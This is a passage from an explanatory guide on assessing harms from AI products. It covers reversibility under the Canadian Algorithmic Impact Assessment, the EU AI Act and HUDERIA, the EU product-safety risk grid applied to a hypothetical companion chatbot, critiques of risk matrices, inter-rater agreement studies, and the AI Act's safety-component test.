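The department's total was 30 points out of 126, or 24%, which made the system Level I. Three more points would have brought it to 26% and Level II. The question can therefore change the level of a system close to a boundary, even though it has little weight in the total.

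The form also asked the department to explain its answers on reversibility and duration. The department wrote about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, but did not mention whether anyone could undo a mistake. In the worst case it described later in the form, a claimant is owed a higher benefit but the software puts them in the "no change" group. Officers would redo the calculation if the claimant asked about their file, and staff would spot-check some of the other closed claims at random.

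The department can reverse the decision and pay the missing money later. But a claimant who doesn't know about the mistake has little reason to ask for a correction, and a random check may never reach their file. Some of these people would probably stay underpaid, so the label "reversible" describes the department's options much better than the likely outcome for claimants.

The tool's wording makes this confusion easy. Its overview refers to the reversibility "of the decision", but the question itself, in the secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), is better worded and is about whether "the impacts resulting from the decision" are reversible. The same text has a separate question about how long the effects could last, which helps because a harm that lasts for years can still be reversible, and a very brief one can leave permanent damage.

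Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, as Kaye (2024) points out in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. She also reports that the secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others. The weights are therefore a policy choice, and the percentages are not measurements of harm.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. An effect whose reversibility is unknown therefore gets the same points as a reversible one. A company that sells an AI product should instead treat a harm as hard to reverse until it has evidence of recovery, because scoring unknown harms as reversible gives it a reason not to look for that evidence.

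### The AI Act's rule and the HUDERIA method

The EU's AI Act uses a fixed rule instead of points. Article 7 lets the European Commission add new uses of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems, and Article 7(2) lists the factors it must consider before doing so. One factor is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. But the Commission may not treat an outcome as "easily corrigible or reversible" if it has an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights. The original 2021 proposal applied this rule only to health and safety, and the final law added fundamental rights.

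The addition matters for decisions about people. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity. Even if the employer can put her back on the shortlist with a click, the Commission can't treat the harm as easy to reverse, because discrimination affects a fundamental right.

The rule helps the Commission decide which uses need strict regulation. It isn't meant for grading individual harms and would be a poor guide for that. It treats such outcomes as "not easily reversible" rather than irreversible, and that label covers everything from a sprained ankle to a death. A company that copied the rule into a risk file would therefore rate a sprained ankle and a death the same. The company can still use the rule's order of reasoning, which considers the effect on the person before the ease of correcting the software.

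The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, has a method that suits individual cases better. HUDERIA, which its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted in November 2024, is a voluntary way of assessing what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Besides the probability of a harm, an assessor considers three aspects of how severe it is:

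- **Scale** is how serious the harm is.
- **Scope** is how many people it affects.
- **Reversibility** is how far somebody can restore those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

The approach resembles the United Nations' 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights, under which severity depends on scale, scope and "irremediable character". If the companion chatbot leaks the conversations of 50,000 users, the scale may be modest for most of them, but the scope is large and nobody can reverse the leak. If the taxi breaks a worker's thigh bone, the scale is greater, but the scope is one person and the worker will probably recover. The EU table would have to fit each of these harms into one row, whereas HUDERIA shows how they differ.

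Even with these factors visible, someone still has to decide which harm is worse. Two reasonable assessors could disagree about whether lasting embarrassment for thousands of people outweighs one broken leg, but they would at least know where they differed.

The UN principles also advise companies that can't address every harm at once to start with the most severe harms and those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. This is another reason to look for slow harms early. A chatbot user who has slept badly for a month can probably recover quickly, but after a year the same user may have lost a job and most of their friends.

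### Does compensation or an appeal make a harm reversible?

A company might object that nearly every harm is reversible in the sense that matters, because the company can pay compensation or the person can appeal. This is partly right. If a billing assistant overcharges a customer by €80 and the company refunds the money the next day with an apology, hardly any of the harm remains. Courts also distinguish harms that money can repair from those it can't. Before granting an urgent order, an American court generally considers whether the harm would be "irreparable", which roughly means that money could not make up for it later.

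Compensation can undo a financial loss because it replaces the money the person lost. A worker who breaks a leg is better off with a payment that covers lost wages and a wheelchair ramp, but the bone takes just as long to heal. Compensation doesn't speed recovery from depression either. If a payment counted as recovery, a company could lower an injury's severity rating by buying more insurance, without making its product any safer.

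Article 7(2) of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider whether existing law gives people effective redress, but explicitly excludes claims for damages from that assessment.

Appeals are harder to judge, because a successful appeal really does change the outcome. Suppose that software wrongly refuses somebody a housing benefit of €900 a month, and that an appeal takes seven months. The office then pays everything it owes:

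7 × €900 = €6,300

The back payment covers the applicant's loss on paper, but if the landlord evicted them in the third month, it doesn't return the flat or undo a child's change of school. Although the decision could be reversed at any point, the harm was mostly reversible only for about the first two months.

Many people never appeal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants, 200 of them appeal and 150 win. An appeal route exists for everyone, but 850 people still don't have the benefit. A company that records the harm as "reversible on appeal" is describing what happened to only 15% of the people it harmed. Those 150 may also have been the best able to cope, since an appeal takes time, confidence and often help.

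The Canadian questionnaire handles this point well by counting a process for challenging decisions as a mitigation, in a separate section from the impact, and giving no credit for it in the answer on reversibility. In the unemployment-insurance assessment, the appeal route earned Employment and Social Development Canada 2 mitigation points. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points still gets 15% off its risk score, but readers can see where the reduction came from.

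A company can do the same by first grading the harm as if nobody complained, then separately recording the remedy, the share of affected people likely to use it and how long it takes. The company has a much better case for calling the harm reversible if it finds and corrects wrong decisions without waiting for complaints, because the correction also reaches people who didn't know anything was wrong.

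### Grading a partial recovery from psychological harm

Psychological harm is often partly reversible. A user's depression may lift while they still sleep badly, or they may feel well but have lost their job. An assessor first needs to establish what the person could do before the product affected them, because comparing them with their worst month makes almost any improvement look like a recovery.

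The EU's wording for level 2 allows minor after-effects, since recovery need only be "more or less complete" within six months. If the chatbot's user is back at work and seeing friends by then, but still has an occasional bad night, level 2 seems right. If they can work only half their old hours, level 3 is safer, even if they are still improving. A falling score on the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire, isn't enough evidence of recovery by itself, because a person's symptoms can ease well before they return to work or see friends again.

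Small but permanent after-effects are hard to grade, as they are with physical injuries. Suppose the user recovers within four months but never again feels comfortable confiding in anyone online. Raising the grade to 3 would put the user alongside people who can't work, but leaving it at 2 without comment would suggest a full recovery. The grade can stay at 2, with "permanent in part" and a sentence on what remains added to the file.

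Losses caused by the illness need their own entry. A job, a marriage or a year of school may not come back when the symptoms go, and the EU's column for other harm offers a rough way to grade such losses. A student can usually repeat a failed year with some help, which suggests level 2. A friendship that a 15-year-old loses while ill is harder to grade, because nobody, including a specialist, can restore it. A precise grade would be misleading, so a plain description is better.

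People who have had one episode of depression are more likely than others to have another, so a user whose symptoms have gone may still be worse off than before. Calling every depression permanent for that reason would be excessive, so a later episode gets its own scenario.

Before the product goes on sale, a company with reasonable evidence about how long such illnesses last can divide the scenario between two grades. Suppose that the chatbot makes 1 user in 1,000 depressed, and that 70% of them recover within six months:

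- Level 2: 1/1,000 × 0.7 = 7 in 10,000
- Level 3: 1/1,000 × 0.3 = 3 in 10,000

The two results have to add up to the original 1 in 1,000. This check is needed because dividing a scenario makes each part look rarer, just as adding unnecessary steps does. An assessor who split the depression scenario into ten versions with slightly different recoveries could make each one seem negligible.

The recovery rate should come from people whose circumstances are similar to the users'. Patients in a clinical trial get treatment promptly, while a lonely person who confides only in a chatbot may get none for a year. If 70% of people recover with therapy but only half of the users are likely to get it, 70% is too high an estimate for all users.

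The company should also record when recovery is likely to become harder. For the chatbot's user, that might be the date when sick pay ends or a university stops accepting late coursework. Unlike a label such as "partly reversible", a date gives the company a deadline for contacting the user and correcting the fault.

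## Combining the answers into one risk level

By this point, the risk file lists each scenario's kind of harm, its severity, when it would appear and how far the person would recover. The safety team still has to decide which scenarios to deal with first and whether any is bad enough to take the product offline. EU authorities use a fixed procedure to assign each scenario a risk level, and companies can apply it to their own products. It combines only severity, which already takes recovery into account, and probability.

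### The EU procedure

The European Commission laid down these steps in Delegated Regulation 2024/3173:

1. Give each step of the harm scenario a probability.
2. Multiply the probabilities.
3. Find the band that contains the result.
4. Read the risk level from the grid, in the column for the severity of the harm.
5. Do the same for every other scenario, and give the product the highest level that any of them reaches.

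Severity uses the earlier scale from 1 (minor) to 4 (life-threatening), and the probability covers the product's whole foreseeable lifetime.

| Band | Probability | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very frequent | 50% or more | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Frequent | 1/10 to 1/2 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Common | 1/100 to 1/10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
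| Occasional | 1/1,000 to 1/100 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Unlikely | 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Unusual | 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Rare | 1/1,000,000 to 1/100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Extremely rare | 1/1,000,000 or less | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Between severity levels 2 and 4, going up one level raises the risk as much as making the harm ten times as likely. In the grid, one death therefore counts roughly the same as ten long illnesses, or a hundred illnesses that pass within six months. The regulation gives no reason for the factor of ten. Minor harms never reach "serious", even if most users suffer them.

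In the earlier hammer example, the redundant step lowered the probability from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 12,000. If blindness in one eye counts as severity 3, that reduction moves the hammer from high to medium risk.

### A fatal scenario for the chatbot

Suppose the companion chatbot's maker writes a scenario that ends in a suicide, with these invented figures:

1. During a bad month, the chatbot repeatedly confirms a user's worst thoughts about themselves (1 in 100).
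2. The conversations bring on a suicidal crisis (1 in 50).
3. The user dies by suicide (1 in 40).

1/100 × 1/50 × 1/40 = 1/200,000

That is in the "rare" band, and for a fatal harm the grid gives a medium risk.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is conditional on the steps before it. The 1 in 50 has to apply to users who were already having a bad month and whose chatbot then confirmed their worst thoughts. If the assessor used the rate of suicidal crises among all users, say 1 in 500, the result would be 1 in 2 million and the risk would look low. The assessor could also overestimate the risk by counting crises that would have happened without the chatbot.

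The result is also sensitive to errors in the estimates. Because the procedure multiplies the steps, it makes no difference which one is wrong:

| One step is really | Probability of death | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 1/200,000 | Medium |
| 3 times as likely | about 1/67,000 | High |
| 30 times as likely | about 1/6,700 | Serious |

The company can probably estimate the first step to within a factor of three by reading a sample of conversations. The second step is much harder to estimate because trials of chatbots have been too small to detect rare crises. That estimate could quite possibly be wrong by a factor of thirty.

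The fatal scenario also has to be compared with the others. Under the earlier figures, 3 in 10,000 users develop a depression that lasts more than six months. That is severity 3 in the "unlikely" band, so the risk is high, which sets the level for the whole product. A threefold error in the estimate for the fatal scenario would not change that level, but a thirtyfold error would raise it to serious.

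### A thousand users or a hundred million

The grid rates the risk from one product to the people who use it or are near it, and the number of products sold plays no part. If the chatbot has 100 million users, the expected number of deaths over its lifetime is:

100,000,000 × 1/200,000 = 500

The fatal scenario is still rated medium. A rival app with 1,000 users and a 1 in 5,000 chance of fatal harm per user would be rated serious, although the expected number of deaths is 0.2.

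There is a good reason to leave the total number of items out of the rating. Somebody who buys an unusual product deserves as much protection as somebody who buys a popular one, and a small manufacturer shouldn't be allowed to sell more dangerous goods because few people own them. But this makes the rating a poor guide to how many people a company or an authority could protect by acting. An authority may well have the total anyway, because the Commission's notification form has a field for it, to be filled in where the figure is available.

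A shared service or fleet also makes it unclear what "the product" is. Suppose each driverless taxi has a 1 in 8,000 chance, over its working life, of breaking a road worker's leg. That is a high risk for one car, but in a fleet of 1,000 identical cars, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 in 8, which is a serious risk. (EU product-safety law leaves such taxis to vehicle law, so the company would be using the grid only for its own purposes.) Likewise, with 100 million users, the chatbot is almost certain to cause at least one death. Treating the whole service as one product would therefore make its risk serious, but the same method would give that rating to almost any product with enough users.

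A company should therefore calculate the risk level per user or per car, so that it can be compared with the levels of other products, and write the expected number of victims beside it. Readers are unlikely to mistake "Medium, about 500 deaths at the current number of users" for a minor problem.

### When an authority must presume a serious risk

In some cases an authority must presume that a risk is serious, whatever the multiplication would give, and may notify the other member states without an individual risk assessment. Some of these cases involve well-known dangers, such as small parts that come off a toy for children under three, or drawstrings around the neck of a young child's clothes.

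The broadest case applies if the product is linked to severe harm ("probable harm levels" of 3 or 4), the danger is inherent in the product's hazard, and users either can't reasonably be expected to protect themselves or haven't been adequately told how.

The companion chatbot might well meet this test. Its user can't see that it tends to agree with bleak thoughts, and someone in the middle of a depression would find it hard to notice that a sympathetic reply is making them worse. A line under the text box that reads "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't help much. The company's best defence would rest on the word "probable". If it means that the harm has to be likely, 1 in 200,000 is far too low. If it refers to the severity expected when something does go wrong, the chatbot could be a serious risk despite its medium rating. The second reading fits the purpose of the presumption better, since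 a test that required a likely harm of level 3 or 4 would add almost nothing to the grid. But that reading would also cover a great many products, and the regulation doesn't settle which one applies.

The regulation has no procedure for companies to rebut the presumption. Another member state can disagree about the risk level, but has to explain its own assessment in detail.

### The incentive created by voluntary recalls

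An authority must also presume a serious risk if the company has voluntarily recalled or withdrawn the product. This reverses the usual order, in which the risk level helps to decide what the company should do.

Suppose two companies sell equally dangerous chatbots, both rated medium risk. One takes its chatbot offline for two weeks as a precaution, and the other leaves its chatbot running while engineers work on a patch. If an authority treats the suspension as a withdrawal, which seems plausible, the more careful company gets a serious-risk notification. The Commission then publishes selected details online, and authorities in other countries have to follow up. The company that kept its chatbot running may get no notification, since a patch doesn't obviously count as a withdrawal or recall. A company that knows this has a reason to prefer a patch even when it isn't confident the patch will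 work.

The rule still has a sensible basis. Recalling physical goods is expensive, so a manufacturer that does it voluntarily probably has evidence of real danger, and authorities elsewhere need to know quickly. EU law also requires manufacturers to correct dangerous products without waiting for an order. A company that delays to avoid the label risks a compulsory recall and a much worse position in court if somebody is hurt. It is hard to measure how often companies still avoid voluntary recalls, because there is no record of the recalls they didn't make.

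The argument from cost is weaker for hosted software, because switching off one feature over a weekend can be cheap. Users would be better off if companies did this readily. A company can at least keep the incentive out of its own assessment by finishing the risk calculation before anyone discusses what to do, and by recording the calculated level separately from the legal presumption.

### Point scores and "worst dimension decides"

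The EU grid works much like a point score. An assessor can number the probability bands from 1 (extremely rare) to 8 (very frequent) and add the severity level. A total of 8 or more is serious, 7 is high, 6 is medium and anything lower is low. This matches the grid exactly for severity levels 2 to 4. The grid rates minor harms lower than their totals suggest, so that a common but trivial harm doesn't get the same rating as a rare and grave one. If 1 user in 20 cries for a week, the total is 7, the same as for the long depression, but the grid rates the crying medium and the depression high.

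Adding points works here because there are only two inputs and most bands differ by a factor of ten, so adding a point is like multiplying by ten. Scores that add up the answers to dozens of questions don't have this property. In the Canadian questionnaire, for example, low scores for data and technology can hide an irreversible effect on people.

Another method is to rate each aspect of a product separately and let the worst rating decide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule within each of five aspects of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. A chatbot that gives good crisis information but also discourages the user from seeking human help gets the worst rating for guiding people to care. The rule suits a safety test because it doesn't let good behaviour cancel out dangerous behaviour.

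Rating whole products by the severity of their worst possible harm is too blunt. Ladders, kettles and cars can all kill, so they would all get the top rating, and the company would have no way to tell which product needs attention first. This rule is more useful for choosing which scenarios deserve a full calculation.

The last step of the EU procedure applies a similar rule across scenarios. This prevents a company from hiding one bad scenario among twenty harmless ones, but it doesn't account for how scenarios add up. Suppose the chatbot has ten different ways of causing a death, each with a probability of 1 in 200,000. Each scenario is rated medium, so the product is too, but a user's total chance of fatal harm is about 1 in 20,000, which would be rated high. An assessor can catch this by adding the probabilities of all scenarios that end in the same severity, as long as they don't count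 the same deaths twice.

### The case against risk matrices

Grids that combine severity with probability are called risk matrices, and they have long been criticized. Cox (2008) analyzed their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Many of the other pairs get the same rating even when one risk is far larger. In the EU grid, a fatal harm with a probability of 1 in 9,000 and one with a probability of 1 in 3 are both rated serious.

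Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Cox demonstrated this with a grid of two rows and two columns, which Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain. Severity and frequency each count as "low" or "high". A hazard that is low on both is a low risk, and one that is high on only one of them is a medium risk. Now suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1, that "high" starts at 0.5, and that more severe hazards are rarer, so that frequency = 0.75 − severity:

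- A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. The grid rates it low, and severity × frequency is 0.14.
- A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05. The grid rates it medium, and severity × frequency is 0.035.

The "medium" risk is only a quarter as large as the "low" one. Cox concludes that when frequency falls as severity rises, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would give better decisions. This pattern is common, since people have usually worked hardest to prevent the most serious harms. It probably holds for chatbots too, because they upset users much more often than they cause deaths.

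The EU grid avoids this error for severity levels 2 to 4 as long as harm at each level really is ten times as bad as harm at the level below. Someone who thinks that a death is a hundred times as bad as a long depression would get a different order. Measured in long depressions, the chatbot's two scenarios are:

- Long depression: 3/10,000 × 1 = 0.0003 per user (rated high)
- Death: 1/200,000 × 100 = 0.0005 per user (rated medium)

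On that view, the grid ranks the larger risk below the smaller one. An assessor who doesn't accept the tenfold weighting should say so in the file, because otherwise that moral judgement goes into the risk level without anyone noticing.

### What defenders reply

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on real data about twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada. Severe infections were much rarer than mild ones (the correlation was −0.81), a pattern that can produce Cox's error. Even so, the matrix put every infection in the right category relative to the others. The error appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections to fill gaps in the data. They also confirmed that one category can cover very different risks, since the largest "low" risk was a thousand times the smallest. They concluded that people should keep using matrices "to inform,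 but not drive" decisions.

This data set shows that reversals can be mathematically possible yet cause little trouble in practice. It can't show that they are rare in general, particularly as blood services had already removed the worst risks. Talbot, a risk-management practitioner, makes the related point that critics tend to study badly designed matrices without the information that people would normally use with them. Cox recommended caution and careful explanation, but did not tell people to abandon matrices.

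Experiments on readers give defenders of risk matrices only modest support. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 people for *How People Understand Risk Matrices* and found that a matrix didn't always help people more than plain text. Labels that showed how steeply the scales rise made a matrix easier to use. The Winton Centre at Cambridge, where most of the team worked, designed an improved version whose cells grow with the risk, but its users answered only 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly.

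*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessments that use probability distributions. That would show the differences between risks with the same rating, but the chatbot company would still have to guess how often its conversations cause a crisis. A reasonable compromise is to use the grid for the legal category and keep the underlying numbers next to it, so that the company can compare them when it has to choose between two "high" risks.

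### How far assessors agree

People who enter the same severity and probability into a grid get the same risk level, but people often choose different values. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from guessing.

Clinicians can agree fairly well on the harm from bad medical advice. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, took 61 published hospital cases and wrote plausible but wrong next steps, to see whether AI models would repeat them. Clinicians graded how much harm each step could do, on a five-level scale from none to death. Two clinicians independently graded each of 114 steps and chose the same level 78.1% of the time (kappa 0.72). Giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa to between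 0.81 and 0.88, so many of the disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

Agreement was much worse for chatbot replies about mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies on five-point scales after a 90-minute training session. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The correlation was 0.27 over all eight scales, 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where a company most needs a reliable rating.

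In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One focused mainly on whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried about safe but cold replies that would make a person close the chat and not try again. The third wanted replies to consider the user's culture and say clearly that the user was talking to an AI. More training might not have removed these differences, though three people are too few to show how common each view is.

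In the same study, the psychiatrists' ratings for severity and likelihood were closely correlated (0.91), although a harm can be grave and unlikely. They seem to have judged how dangerous a reply felt overall and used that impression for both ratings. Any method that multiplies severity by probability would then count the same impression twice. If an assessor does the same with the EU grid, a frightening scenario gets a higher rating on both axes and a higher risk level than it should.

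Bentley and colleagues got much better agreement on a similar subject. Three of six clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale like kappa's, and a language model that used the same form agreed with their majority view at 0.81. Raters can agree on such items more easily than on how much harm a reply might do. The clinicians also all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received feedback as they rated, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

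### Agreement on legal categories and incident ratings

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, with no multiplication. This ought to make agreement easier, but the evidence is mixed. appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) examined more than 100 business systems under the draft law. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and left the other 40% unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets* later used a language model to classify 628 German AI start-ups and put about a quarter in the high-risk category. That figure is more definite, but it comes from a single classifier, so it doesn't show whether a second one would have produced the same results.

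*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested how well AI classifies scenarios written for the test. The AI identified 88% of the high-risk systems, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. It had more trouble separating "limited" from "minimal" risk. The law may be part of the reason. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, points out that the transparency duties usually called "limited risk" apply alongside the other levels. A chatbot can therefore be high-risk and also have to tell users that it is an AI. A test that allows only one label will therefore produce disagreements unrelated to the classifier's skill.

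In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters agreed reasonably well (kappa = 0.69) when they sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three categories. But they were classifying legal requirements, so the result doesn't show whether they would assign the same risk level to a product.

Even if everyone agreed on a system's legal category, that wouldn't make it a good measure of the system's risk. *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues) argues that the 2023 draft of the AI Act can misstate how dangerous a particular system is because it relies on broad fields of use. The paper proposes rating each system's risk scenarios. This would bring the Act closer to product-safety law, but it would also introduce the disagreements about severity and probability.

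MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates harms that have already been reported. A language model reads the reports on each incident and gives it a severity from "negligible" to "catastrophic" in each of 13 categories, including physical, psychological and financial harm. Keeping the categories separate avoids deciding how much lost money equals a broken leg. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses an export from June 2026 that contained 1,498 incidents. Giudici and colleagues warn against treating the severity levels as evenly spaced, since the step from level 2 to level 3 may not be as large as the step from level 4 to level 5.

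MIT says the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two human experts agree with each other, and that an article will follow. This is reassuring only if human experts agree with each other, and *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) notes that curators of the underlying database often give the same incident different severities because the reports are incomplete. The tracker is a good source of cases for a company's scenarios, but the company should read the reports before copying the tracker's severity ratings.

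### The 2026 Delphi study

The largest group of assessors took part in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. They considered 24 kinds of risk to society, such as cyberattacks and false information, over five years. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

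For vulnerability, the researchers counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of experts chose the median answer and at least 90% were within one point of it. When the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings met this test, compared with only 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap comes from the scale, because a median at the top answer means at least half of the experts chose it, which is already close to 60%. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a company should expect most of its arguments to be about products in the middle of the scale.

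To rate severity, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels, and the researchers set no consensus threshold. The typical answer was "substantial" harm, but experts differed sharply over the chance of a catastrophe, which for physical harm meant more than a million deaths. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate of that chance was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4%. The interval describes the uncertainty in the average, not the spread of the experts' answers.

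The scale also had a gap between "severe" financial loss, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" loss, which began at $100 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose a level that didn't fit, and two experts who expected the same loss could have chosen different levels. A company that writes its own scale should check that every amount belongs to exactly one level.

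### What an assessor should do about disagreement

At least two people should rate each important scenario separately before they discuss it, because once a senior colleague has said "medium", the others may stop looking for reasons to disagree. They should estimate severity and each probability at different times, or have different people do it, so that one general impression doesn't decide both.

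They can then check whether their disagreement changes the risk level. Suppose one assessor of the fatal chatbot scenario puts the second step at 1 in 50 and another puts it at 1 in 80. The total is 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 320,000. The risk is medium either way, so they can record both figures without resolving the disagreement. If the second assessor instead says 1 in 10, the total is 1 in 40,000 and the risk is high, so the disagreement is worth a week of someone's time to resolve.

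The two assessors should next find out what they disagree about. If one has read more chat logs than the other, they can both read the same logs. If they disagree about whether a cold but safe reply is a failure, more data won't settle it. Someone responsible for the product has to choose a standard, and the file should record who chose it and why.

Averaging assessors' answers is often misleading. If one assessor says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 1,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 20, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 100. The choice of average therefore changes the result fivefold. Jafari and colleagues object similarly to averaging their three psychiatrists' ratings, because the result can be a standard that none of the three would defend.

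Lopez and colleagues settled disagreements by taking the more severe grade. This is a sensible default for severity, where the assessors choose one grade per scenario, but it goes wrong if people apply it to every probability as well. If the highest estimate for each of the chatbot's three steps is three times the original one, the combined probability rises by a factor of 27:

27 × 1/200,000 = about 1/7,400

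The risk level rises from medium to serious, although no single assessor may believe that all three steps are that likely. It is better for each assessor to calculate a complete result from their own figures, and for the file to give the range of those results.

The grid can also show the range. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz had healthcare professionals try a method that shows uncertainty about both severity and probability as an area instead of a single cell. For the chatbot's fatal scenario, that area might stretch from medium to serious. The company should then plan for a serious risk until it has narrowed the estimate, starting with the step that widens the range most, which here is the chance that the conversations bring on a crisis.

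## Assigning a tier to a safety-critical system

A risk level rates how dangerous a product is. For equipment whose failure can injure people, such as a lift or a driverless taxi, engineers also assign a safety integrity tier, which sets how rigorously a company must build and test a safety-related function. To assign a risk level with the EU grid, somebody has to estimate the chance of a fault. The tier instead depends on what would happen if the fault occurred, and the worse the outcome, the harder the company must work to make the fault unlikely. An engineer can therefore assign a tier before anybody has written the software.

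In the European Union, the first step is to determine whether the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk. The Act puts strict duties on AI that acts as a safety component of certain products. It classifies such components only as high-risk or not, with no further tiers.

### The safety-component test

The AI Act treats a component as a safety component if it is intended to fulfil a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

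The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both but narrowed the first. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, so being part of a regulated product isn't enough.

The amendment also added an exclusion to Article 6. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. The next paragraph narrows this exclusion considerably, because AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, even if the company calls it a convenience feature.

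Unlike the definition, the two paragraphs don't mention property. Suppose a fault in an optimisation system could flood an empty cellar but couldn't hurt anyone. The definition seems to cover this system, but the exception for dangerous failures refers only to health and safety, so the exclusion might still apply. Until a court or the final guidance settles this, a cautious company would treat such a system as a safety component.

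### Examples on each side of the line

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the test to ordinary products:

| AI system | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a factory robot when a person enters its cell | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent injury |
| Makes a household gas burner more efficient | Yes, if a fault could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion | Its purpose is saving energy, but its failure is dangerous |
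| Times the closing of lift doors | It may be | The doors could injure somebody |
| Keeps a car in its lane | It may be | It could steer the car into a collision |
| Learns a household's routine and sets the thermostat | Normally not | A fault means discomfort or a higher bill |
| Recommends music in a connected toy | No | A fault endangers nobody |

The burner and the thermostat both save energy, so a company that classifies systems only by purpose would put them in the same category. The intent test uses the instructions, technical documents and advertising as evidence. The consequence test uses the system's design and an analysis of how it can fail, which the provider can't change by rewording its advertising.

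The Commission interprets failure broadly to include wrong outputs, late responses, gradual loss of accuracy and misclassifications that lead to dangerous control decisions, as long as the danger is more than theoretical. The hypothetical taxi's software fails in this sense when it classifies a gap between two cones as an open lane. Purely financial loss, reputational harm and inconvenience do not count as endangering anyone.

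The Commission published these guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the amendment became law, and took comments until 23 July. Its AI Act help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, describes them as a draft awaiting formal adoption. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, expected the final version by the end of the year, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The final version, like the Commission's product-safety guidelines, will not be binding.

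### Outside assessment, machinery and the two dates

An AI system used as a safety component is high-risk only if the product that contains it falls under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before sale. The amendment excludes products that need this check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

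The Commission's draft guidelines treat "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" as the decisive factor in whether the condition is met. This includes cases where a manufacturer may check its own product, but only by following official harmonised standards. Many companies had assumed that the condition wasn't met if they could do their own checks. The law firm Osborne Clarke calls the Commission's interpretation "expansive" in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). It expects more AI systems to count as high-risk than a plain reading of the Act would suggest, and advises businesses to check again whether theirs are out of scope. The Act's wording seems to favour the narrower reading, since a self-check isn't a check by a third party. The Commission argues that a manufacturer shouldn't be able to change its product's classification by choosing a different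 procedure, and a recital in the new toy regulation supports this view.

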